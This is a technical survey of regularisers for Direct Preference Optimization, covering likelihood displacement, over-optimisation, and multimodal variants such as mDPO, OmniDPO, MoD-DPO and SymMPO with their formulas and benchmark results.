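# Regularisers for preference optimisation: which need modality-specific design or extra labels, and which do not

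## What a regulariser does in preference optimisation, and what it can depend on

Preference optimisation trains a generative model on comparisons. For a given input, such as a question, a person or another model compares two outputs and labels the better one *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The two labelled outputs form a preference pair. Training on many thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that people choose. Developers use the technique mostly late in building chatbots, after training the model on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. Researchers have since applied it to models that generate images or take images and sound as input.

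A comparison records that one output beat another, but not by how much or why. A model with billions of adjustable parameters can fit such records in many ways, some of which make it worse. A *regulariser* is a loss term, weight or constraint that limits how the model may change while it fits the comparisons. Some regularisers work only on images, or only with one kind of generator. Some need further labels from people, while others need only what the training run already has.

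### The loss that regularisers modify

Most of these regularisers modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that has two stages after the usual fine-tuning.

In the first stage a separate network, the reward model, learns to score outputs. It learns from the preference pairs by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one output beats the other:

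$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") output, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") output and $r$ the score, or reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for the chosen output gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. This property makes DPO simple, but it also causes many of its problems.

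The second stage trains the model itself, which the literature calls the *policy* and writes as $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ for its parameters. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

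$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs and the outputs that the policy generates for them. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. This KL term is the regulariser that DPO inherits. Rafailov and colleagues justify it by saying that it keeps the policy to outputs that the reward model scores accurately and preserves variety in what the policy produces.

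The objective has an exact solution. For any reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing that sum for a language model is hopeless in practice, because there are far too many possible texts. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

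$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends on the input alone, it is the same for both outputs of a pair, and the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula cancels it. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Choosing the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable then means minimising the DPO loss:

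$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs. Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward* of an output, and the difference between the two rewards in a pair is the *margin*. Training raises the margin without using a separate reward model or generating new outputs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one of the newest variants, still builds on this margin.

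The number $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in reward change the probabilities of outputs. If one output earns one unit of reward more than another, its odds against the other in the exact solution are about 7 times those in the reference model when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times when $\beta$ is 0.1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the trained model move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

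The reference model is usually the policy after fine-tuning on good examples. Where no such model existed, Rafailov and colleagues first trained one on the chosen outputs so that the reference would be close to the data. The choice matters because every implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that this reward becomes unreliable where the reference probability is very small and is undefined where it is zero.

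### Why the loss needs help

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and each output is described by its log-ratio, the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The table compares an untrained policy with two possible results of training.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
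| Policy A | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Policy B | −20 | −40 | 2 | 0.127 |

Policy A produces the chosen output about 148 times as often as the reference model does, which is what a developer would hope for, while Policy B produces it about 485 million times less often than the reference model. The two policies have the same loss because both margins equal $0.1 \times 20$. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination, meaning that adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected outputs doesn't change the loss.

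Further training does not reliably repair policy B either. In each update, DPO scales a pair's influence by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. That weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the margin is large enough, there is little incentive to raise the chosen output's probability again. The shrinking weight does offer some protection, however. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weight, and on summarisation it produced long strings of the word "when".

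*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same diagnosis by noting that fitting a pair gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. In its example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen output and 0.01 for the rejected one, and the target is a 10-in-11 preference for the chosen output. The chosen output must then be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, even though the rejected output's probability has doubled. So do 0.001 and 0.00005, where both have collapsed. The two probabilities can rise only until they add up to one, but they can fall towards zero without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds a reason to expect them to fall. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so lowering an already small rejected probability changes the loss more than raising the chosen one by the same amount.

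An obvious objection is that the objective behind DPO contained a KL term, which should have ruled out policy B. Raheja and Pochhi answer that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training. Guo and colleagues are more exact about what goes missing. They split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preference labels and a part that does not. For one pair with margin $m$, the split comes to

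$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{m}{2} + \log 2$$

The first term falls as the margin grows, so it favours a larger margin. The second rises with the size of the margin, whether the margin is positive or negative, so it acts as a regulariser. At a margin of 2, the three terms are −1, 0.434 and 0.693, which add up to the 0.127 in the table.

Guo and colleagues show that the second term, averaged over all pairs of possible outputs, reaches zero only when the policy equals the reference model. The probabilities of all outputs cannot rise or fall together, because they must add up to one. However, a real data set may hold just two outputs per input. The probabilities of both can then fall, and the lost probability goes to outputs that nobody compared. DPO's regulariser is therefore sound in theory, but the training data are too sparse for it to work as intended. Many proposed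 additions try to restore the regularisation lost to sparse data. Others protect something that a distance between probability distributions does not measure, such as whether an output still means the right thing.

### The failures that regularisers address

Policy B is an extreme case of *likelihood displacement*, in which the probability of chosen outputs falls during training even as the margin grows. This does no harm if the probability moves to paraphrases of the chosen output. But in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the refusals to answers that complied.

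*Over-optimisation* occurs when further gains on the training signal make the outputs worse by the standard that the signal is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a synthetic setting, where a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges and a second model learnt to imitate it. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues (2023) left open whether it would also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

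*Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) addresses *drift in meaning*. It trains a language model to rewrite a user's prompt so that an image generator makes a more attractive picture, but that picture may no longer show what the user asked for. The paper measures how well the picture matches the original prompt with CLIP, an *encoder* (a frozen model that turns data into vectors so that similarity can be computed) that handles both text and images. On one set of test prompts, the score was 0.268 for the users' own wording, 0.255 after DPO and 0.242 after supervised fine-tuning alone, so preference training is probably not the only cause of the drift.

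The last failure, *neglect of the image or sound*, occurs in models that take in more than text. If a model can tell the chosen answer from the rejected one by wording alone, it can fit the pair while making little use of the image or sound. The next section covers this problem because the remedies often act directly on the image or sound.

### The claim about modality and annotation

Mohamed and colleagues (preprint, July 2025) also write that many existing regularisers are "tailored to specific modalities or require additional annotation", and that this limits how far the techniques scale and how generally they apply. A *modality* is a kind of data, such as text, image, audio or video. If they are right, a developer training a speech model on preferences can reuse little of the work on images, and even less with a tight budget for labels.

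The support for the sentence is thin. It cites SEE-DPO (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) and a paper on annotation-efficient preference optimisation (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) in a single bracket, without indicating which half of the sentence each supports. Presumably the first is cited for modality and the second for annotation. Two papers are weak support for "many", and the second, judging by its title, is about needing fewer labels, so it is an odd citation for the claim that regularisers need more. Later sections check both citations against the papers.

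Other evidence could still support the claim. The same paragraph of *Sem-DPO* mentions a method for sharpening low-resolution photographs and another that penalises mismatches between picture and text. Both look like better examples of dependence on a modality than a general reader could guess from the citations. Mohamed and colleagues' own remedy gives less weight to pairs whose chosen output strays from the input's meaning. It also depends on an outside encoder, which they list as a limitation.

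### Four things a method may need

Existing surveys sort these methods by their place in the theory. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, group them by the component of the DPO loss that they change, and Raheja and Pochhi treat regularisation as one of three design choices, next to the model of preference and the source of the data. Such groupings show how the formulas relate to one another. They are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a method will run on a particular kind of data with the labels at hand. For that purpose, four questions apply to every method:

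- (a) Does it need a way of altering inputs of one modality? Cropping makes sense for a photograph and has no direct equivalent for a sentence.
- (b) Does it need one kind of generator? A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and a penalty on those steps has no ready counterpart in a model that writes one word after another.
- (c) Does it need an outside encoder or model? The reference model does not count here, because it is a copy of the policy and standard DPO uses it anyway.
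- (d) Does it need labels beyond the preference pairs, such as a rating for each output, whether a person or a machine supplies them?

Many regularisers of the DPO loss fit a common template, which helps to locate the dependency:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\cdot(-\log\sigma(m))\,\big] + \lambda R$$

The weight $w$ sets how much each pair counts, $R$ is an added penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Plain DPO has $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. What a method requires depends on what is needed to compute $w$ or $R$. For example, Asadi and colleagues propose a penalty made entirely of log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so the answer to all four questions is no. Mohamed and colleagues compute $w$ with a text encoder, so the answer to (c) is yes.

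Close relatives can differ on this test. One way to stop the margin from growing without end is to replace the certainty that the chosen output is better with a softer target, say 90%. The loss is then lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises beyond it. Asadi and colleagues describe a variant called conservative DPO, which uses the same target for every pair and needs no further information. They also describe another, RPO, which has the same form of loss but works out a separate target for each pair from ratings of the two outputs. RPO therefore depends on extra labels in the sense of (d), and conservative DPO does not. (Neither fixes the *level* of the two probabilities, since both targets still concern only the margin.)

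The work of making the pairs does not count under (d), because any regulariser applied to those pairs would require it. Mohamed and colleagues, for example, used ImageReward, an automatic image scorer, to mark which prompts were chosen and which rejected. Generating the prompts, rendering the images and marking them took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, whereas plain DPO training took about an hour on a faster one. A method that needs no labels beyond the pairs is *annotation-light*, however much work the pairs took to make.

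*Modality-agnostic* describes a formula that can be computed in the same way for text, images or sound. It does not mean that the formula has been shown to work for all of them. The DPO loss, for example, is computed from probabilities, and nothing in its derivation restricts it to language, but Rafailov and colleagues tested it only on three text tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and named other modalities as future work. The formula also requires the generator to supply the probability of a finished output. A language model does this by multiplying the probabilities of successive words, and a generator that cannot do the equivalent needs an approximation.

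The same distinction applies to *Sem-DPO*, whose weight can be computed for any input and output that some encoder can compare, in principle including sound and video. The experiments cover rewritten text prompts from two small language models, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.5B, for one image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 200 test prompts from each of three collections. They cannot show whether the weighting would help a model that generates images itself, or one that answers questions about a recording.

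## Regularisers that alter the input: cropped images, degraded audio, swapped video

A model that answers questions about pictures takes an image $v$ and a question $q$ and writes an answer $y$. Developers can train it with the DPO loss from the previous section by replacing the input $x$ with the pair $(v, q)$. The chosen answer usually describes the picture correctly, while the rejected one contains a *hallucination*, a claim that the picture does not support. Training on such pairs should teach the model to base its answers on the picture.

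### Why a model can learn without looking

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that reads both images and text, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. GPT-4 then rated both versions' answers about images from 0 to 6 on the MMHalBench benchmark. The version preference-trained without images did about as well as the other, and perhaps slightly better.

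The form of the loss makes this possible. The implicit reward of an answer splits into two parts:

$$r(v,q,y) = f(q,y) + g(v,q,y)$$

Here $f$ is what the answer earns from the question and the wording alone, and $g$ is what it earns from fitting the image. The DPO margin compares two answers to the same image, so it becomes

$$m = \big[f(q,y_w) - f(q,y_l)\big] + \big[g(v,q,y_w) - g(v,q,y_l)\big]$$

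Training only requires the total to grow. If the chosen answers tend to be more cautious than the rejected ones, or more plausible given the question, the model can increase the first bracket and leave the second unchanged. A pair loses influence as its margin grows, so a model that has learned a shortcut from the wording soon gets little training signal to use the image. Wang and colleagues call this *unconditional preference*. Adding more pairs did not fix it in their experiments, where DPO's scores did not rise steadily with the amount of data.

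### The three terms of mDPO

Their remedy, mDPO (multimodal DPO), keeps the standard loss and adds two terms with the same weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cond}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

The standard term compares the chosen and rejected answers under the intact image. The conditional term uses only the chosen answer and compares its reward under the intact image $v$ with its reward under an altered copy $v'$:

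$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cond}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v',q)}\right)$$

Since the question and answer are the same on both sides, $f(q,y_w)$ cancels and only the difference in $g$ remains. The model can lower this term only by making the answer depend more on the image than it does in the reference model.

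The anchor term looks at the chosen answer on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \delta\right)$$

The number $\delta$ is a threshold for the reward, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0, the point at which the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability. This term can tell apart policies A and B from the previous section, which had equal DPO losses. Policy A's chosen output earns a reward of 0.5 and policy B's earns −2, so the anchor loss is 0.47 for A and 2.13 for B. Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive, which is a little stronger than the formula warrants. The loss has no cliff at the threshold, and it goes on rewarding higher probabilities beyond it. (A later section compares other ways of keeping chosen outputs likely.)

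Of mDPO's three terms, only the conditional one depends on a modality, because producing $v'$ requires a way to alter a picture. The standard term and the anchor use probabilities that DPO already computes. The conditional term's formula would accept any kind of input, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could help wherever an input has several parts. The answer to question (a) from the previous section is therefore yes. The answers to the other three are no, since mDPO needs no particular kind of generator, no outside encoder and no additional labels.

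### Which alterations work on images

On Bunny, mDPO scored 2.96 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.28 for DPO. On Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, the share of faulty responses fell from 44.3% to 27.0%. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a larger model, the MMHalBench score rose less, from 2.14 to 2.39, and the share of faulty responses on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 35.7%. Human experts who compared the two Bunny versions rated mDPO's answer as good as or better than DPO's in 89% of cases.

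The pattern of improvement fits the diagnosis. MMHalBench includes questions with a false premise, such as one about an object the picture doesn't contain, and a model that relies on the text will accept the premise. Bunny's score on these questions rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17 under mDPO. On the AMBER benchmark, however, coverage (the share of a picture's objects that the model mentions) fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues consider this minor, but some of the fall in hallucination may come from the model mentioning fewer objects.

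Much depends on how the altered image relates to the original. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of making it, all on Bunny:

| Altered image | MMHalBench score | Faulty responses, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, under 20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| Random crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| A different image at random | 2.81 | 40.7% |

A different image is too easy to recognise as wrong, so the model learns little from rejecting it. The alterations used in MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders, are meant to keep the picture similar to the original, so the altered image may not be clearly worse. The small crop did best, according to Wang and colleagues, because it shares features with the original but holds too little information to support the answer.

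The mDPO experiments also varied the anchors but never the threshold $\delta$, so how sensitive mDPO is to $\delta$ remains open. The added anchors push down the reward of the rejected answer, or of the chosen answer under the altered image. Anchoring the rejected answer as well changed the MMHalBench score from 2.96 to 2.98 and raised faulty responses on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 29.3%. Adding the third anchor lowered the score to 2.85 and raised faulty responses to 34.7%.

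In the ablation, plain DPO scored 2.28, DPO with only the anchor scored 2.36, DPO with only the conditional term scored 2.50, and DPO with both scored 2.96. The joint gain of 0.68 is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, probably because the conditional term, like DPO itself, constrains only a difference in likelihood. The model can satisfy that term by making the answer improbable under both images, but slightly less so under the intact one. The anchor discourages this.

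### From pictures to sound

Cropping has no obvious meaning for a two-second bark. To bring mDPO to recordings, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, kept all three terms of the loss and replaced only the alteration. They tested five candidates on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about audio:

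- deleting the sound altogether
- playing the recording backwards
- adding random noise
- silencing short intervals, up to 15% of the duration
- removing several bands of frequencies

The main test used about 9,700 multiple-choice questions from DCASE 2025, a public competition in recognising sounds. The correct option served as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one. Before training, the model answered 56.0% of the test questions correctly. After training, it answered between 66.6% and 67.4% correctly with each of the five alterations. A second test asked yes-or-no questions about whether a clip contained a given sound. Accuracy there rose from 55.6% to between 79.2% and 83.0% with the four alterations tested, and reversal gave the highest score.

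The choice of alteration mattered far less for sound than for images, which should make the method easier to reuse. Combining reversal, noise and frequency removal raised DCASE accuracy to 70.0%, but the combined training set was three times as large, so some of that gain may come from more training. The setting of $\beta$ made a larger difference than the type of alteration. On the validation questions, accuracy ranged from 64.4% at $\beta = 0.05$ to 71.4% at $\beta = 0.20$.

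It is less clear that the model learnt to use the audio. The following table compares the effect of removing each term with the equivalent results for images.

| Loss | Images: MMHalBench score | Sound: DCASE validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 56.0% |
| All three terms | 2.96 | 71.4% |
| Without the conditional term | 2.36 | 68.9% |
| Without the anchor | 2.50 | 64.0% |
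| Without the standard DPO term | – | 70.4% |

The conditional term mattered most for images, but for sound it contributed 2.5 of the 15.4 points gained, while removing the anchor reduced the gain by 7.4 points. The training data may explain the difference. When the chosen answer is the letter of the correct option, an anchor that raises its probability has much the same effect as supervised training on an answer key. Cosgrove and colleagues report no comparison with supervised training on the same questions, which would have settled the matter. On questions about the timing of sounds, where listening matters most, accuracy rose only from 39.2% to 44.1% at best, against more than 60% for two leading competition entries that used outside training data.

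### Video with a soundtrack

An *omni-modal* model, which takes in video, audio and text together, can go wrong in more ways. It may answer from the text alone, but it may also infer sounds from the pictures or objects from the soundtrack. For example, it may report barking because it sees a dog.

OmniDPO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIDPO*, proposed for such models, gives each modality a conditional term of its own:

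$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OmniDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda_V\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vis}} + \lambda_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aud}}$$

The visual term compares the chosen answer's reward under the full input with its reward when random noise covers the video frames. The audio term does the same with noise in the soundtrack. Both terms have a weight of 1, and there is no anchor. The alteration needed hardly any design, since random noise works on both pixels and sound waves.

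The preference pairs took more work, because Chen and colleagues wanted one answer in each pair to be written with information about the soundtrack and the other without it. They started from video clips with sound and used Qwen2-Audio to describe the audio in words. Qwen2.5-VL then generated the chosen answer from the video and that description, and the rejected answer from the video alone. This produced 9,141 samples from 1,076 videos.

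On AVHBench, which tests whether one modality misleads a model about another, plain DPO on these pairs had little effect on Qwen2.5-Omni. On questions where the audio may mislead the model about what the video shows, accuracy was 74.1% before training, 71.7% with plain DPO and 84.4% with OmniDPO. On questions where the video may mislead it about the audio, accuracy was 67.6% before training, 68.7% with plain DPO and 77.5% with OmniDPO. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gained much less, with OmniDPO ahead of plain DPO by 0.8 and 2.0 points on the two question types.

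Chen and colleagues also trained with one conditional term at a time. With the visual term alone, the model became worse at rejecting false claims about sound. Its rate of correct rejections fell from 78.0% to 63.0% on the part of another benchmark, CMM, that tests misleading associations between audio and language, and from 90.5% to 66.0% on the part that combines video, audio and language. With both terms, the rates were 83.5% and 94.5%. Teaching a model to rely on one modality can thus make it worse at using another, so a developer who adds a new kind of input probably needs to add a term for it.

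### Relevant and irrelevant modalities

OmniDPO applies both conditional terms to every question. If someone asks what colour a car is, the audio term still pushes the model to become less sure of the answer when the soundtrack is noisy, even though the soundtrack has nothing to do with it. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, correct this by treating the relevant and irrelevant modalities differently. (MoD stands for "modality-decoupled".)

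For a question about the picture, they extend the objective from which DPO derives its loss. Let $a'$ and $v'$ be corrupted versions of the audio and video:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r] &- \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\big)\\ &- \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a',v,q)\big)\\ &+ \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v',q)\big)\end{aligned}$$

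The first line is the usual objective. The second is an *invariance* term, which penalises the model if its answers change when the audio is degraded. The third is a *sensitivity* term, which rewards the model if its answers change when the video changes. For a question about the sound, $a'$ and $v'$ swap roles.

This objective has no simple solution as it stands, because the policy appears on both sides of the new KL terms. Chaubey and colleagues therefore treat the policy's output on corrupted inputs as fixed during each training step. Write $\bar\pi$ for that frozen output. The derivation then runs much as it does for DPO and leads to the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with a longer margin:

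$$\begin{aligned}m = \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid a,v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid a,v,q)} &- \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid a,v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid a,v,q)}\\ &- \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid a',v,q)}{\bar\pi(y_l\mid a',v,q)} + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid a,v',q)}{\bar\pi(y_l\mid a,v',q)}\end{aligned}$$

with $\tau = \beta + \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} - \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$. The settings are 0.1 for $\beta$, 0.02 for $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and 0.05 for $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, so $\tau$ is 0.07. Invariance gets the smaller weight because the other modality sometimes helps, as when a bark confirms that the animal in the picture is a dog.

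The frozen terms carry no gradient, so they work by changing each pair's weight in training. If the model still strongly prefers the chosen answer when noise has ruined the video, it is probably guessing, and the last term enlarges the margin, which reduces the pair's weight. If the model still prefers the chosen answer when only the audio is ruined, the invariance term reduces the margin, which increases the pair's weight. Pairs that require the model to use the video therefore have more influence than pairs it can answer without it.

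A further version, MoD-DPO++, subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers to which the reference model assigns high probability given only the text. The paper's final formula places this penalty outside the logistic function, where it cannot affect training because the reference model is frozen. The penalty makes sense only inside the function, as part of the reward margin, which is where the paper's reward formula implies it belongs.

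The new requirement is knowing which modality each question concerns. Chaubey and colleagues needed no separate labelling because they generated the questions themselves. They had models describe the audio and the video of each clip separately, then used GPT-4o to build questions such as whether a given object is visible or is making a sound. For most clips they also combined the video of one file with the audio of another, so that the picture no longer predicted the sound. The rejected answers contain details from the wrong modality. For example, when the soundtrack has a machine whirring and the question is whether a sewing machine is visible, the rejected answer says that one can only hear a machine. This produced 18,112 pairs. A developer with an existing collection of preference pairs would first have to label every question as visual or auditory, which changes the answer to question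 (d) to yes. Labelling takes little work, though, and a language model could probably do it from the question's wording.

Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy on three AVHBench tasks was 72.1% before training, 74.5% after DPO, 75.9% after OmniDPO, 79.7% after MoD-DPO and 80.4% after MoD-DPO++. All four methods used Chaubey and colleagues' own training pairs. Most of the improvement over OmniDPO came from one task, judging whether sound and picture belong together, where accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.7%. The training questions closely resemble the benchmark's, which may inflate all four methods' gains over the untrained model but does not explain the differences between the methods. These scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because the untrained model scores about ten points higher here on one of the shared tasks.

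### Does the alteration make the answer wrong?

The conditional term treats the chosen answer as less suitable for the altered input without checking that it is. A crop may still contain the object in question. Playing a recording backwards leaves most of its sounds recognisable, so "yes, there is a dog" remains correct. If the right answer to a question about a sound is "no", deleting the audio makes that answer more obviously right, yet the loss pushes the model away from it. Chen and colleagues respond that the model should be less sure of the answer when the input is degraded, and that they don't claim the answer is wrong. That defence works for "yes, you can hear them speak", but it fails when the answer is "no" and silence would confirm it.

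Chaubey and colleagues' tests show how much the choice of corruption can matter. Their preferred corruption adds noise gradually over many steps. MoD-DPO++ reached the 80.4% average reported above with 500 steps, 76.9% with 50, and 72.7% with 10. The last is below plain DPO and barely above the untrained model. After 10 steps, the corrupted video is almost the same as the original, so the sensitivity term rewards the model for reacting to a difference that should not affect its answer. Replacing the input with a random clip, which had done badly for mDPO, gave 79.0%.

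The best strength of alteration thus differs between methods. A developer moving to a new modality will probably have to tune the strength, although the audio results suggest that it sometimes makes little difference. The developer could also search for the distortion that most misleads the model on each example, instead of drawing one at random, but this would take more computation.

A related weakness is that a model could satisfy the conditional term by learning to detect damaged images and becoming less confident on them, without getting any better at reading undamaged ones. Tuning would not fix this. In the audio experiments, silence worked nearly as well as subtler changes, which is consistent with this possibility but does not establish it.

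### A second real image with its own answer

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raise two objections to contrastive images of the mDPO kind. One concerns the mathematics. The $\beta\log Z$ part of DPO's reward cancels only when both sides of the comparison share the same input. In the conditional term they do not, and the subtraction leaves a remainder:

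$$\beta\log Z(v,q) - \beta\log Z(v',q)$$

mDPO simply drops it. The conditional term is therefore not a DPO loss in the strict sense, however much it looks like one. How much damage this does is another matter. If one takes the true reward as fixed, the remainder does not depend on the policy's parameters. Leaving it out changes how hard each pair pulls on the policy but not in which direction. The term can still be a reasonable penalty, just without the theoretical backing that its form suggests.

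The other objection is that the supervision is indirect, because the conditional term never gives the model a correct answer for the altered image. This objection is more serious, since without such an answer the model can satisfy the term just by detecting that the image is damaged.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, SymMPO, replaces the damaged copy with a second real image $\tilde v$ that resembles the first, and obtains a preferred answer $\tilde y$ to the same question about it. Each answer then serves as the rejected one for the other image:

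$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v,q,\tilde y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(\tilde v,q,\tilde y) - r(\tilde v,q,y_w)\big)$$

Both comparisons hold the image fixed, so the $Z$ terms cancel. The symmetry also means that the model can widen both margins only by using the images, because a preference for $y_w$ over $\tilde y$ based on style widens the first margin and narrows the second by the same amount. A further term pushes the two margins towards equal size, on the grounds that the images are nearly alike.

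SymMPO also keeps mDPO's anchor and applies it to both images. Each anchor contains only one reward, so its $\log Z$ does not cancel, and the complete loss is less rigorous than the argument for it implies.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same 21,400 image-question pairs for each method, the results were mixed but mostly favourable:

| | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
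| MMHalBench, answers with hallucination | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| AMBER accuracy | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Object HalBench, faulty responses | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

On the last benchmark, which concerns detailed descriptions, both methods with contrastive images did worse than plain DPO, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues had found. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, whose automatic captions leave out fine detail. MMHalBench has only 96 images, so small differences on it deserve little weight, here or in the earlier comparisons.

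The comparison also cannot show that the rigorous derivation caused the improvement, because SymMPO trains on a second answer for every question, which mDPO never sees. Liu and colleagues' tests with other kinds of second image suggest that this extra answer matters. SymMPO beat mDPO when the second image was similar, noisy, synthetic or cropped, but not when it was black and contained nothing meaningful to describe.

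SymMPO therefore needs no method for altering images, but the answer to question (c) is still yes, because Liu and colleagues use the CLIP encoder to find each image's nearest neighbour. The answer to (d) is also yes, because the second image needs a preferred answer, which they generate automatically. One model writes a detailed caption, and another checks sampled answers against it and rewrites them to keep only the claims that agree, so any mistake in the caption passes into the training data.

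Pairing an image with a second one verified to show the opposite finding would ensure that the correct answer for the first is wrong for the second. Cropping the image or adding noise cannot guarantee this. In pathology, for instance, a developer could ask the same question about two real tissue slides, one verified to contain a tumour and the other to contain none. However, a pathologist would have to diagnose any slide that has no verified diagnosis in hospital records.

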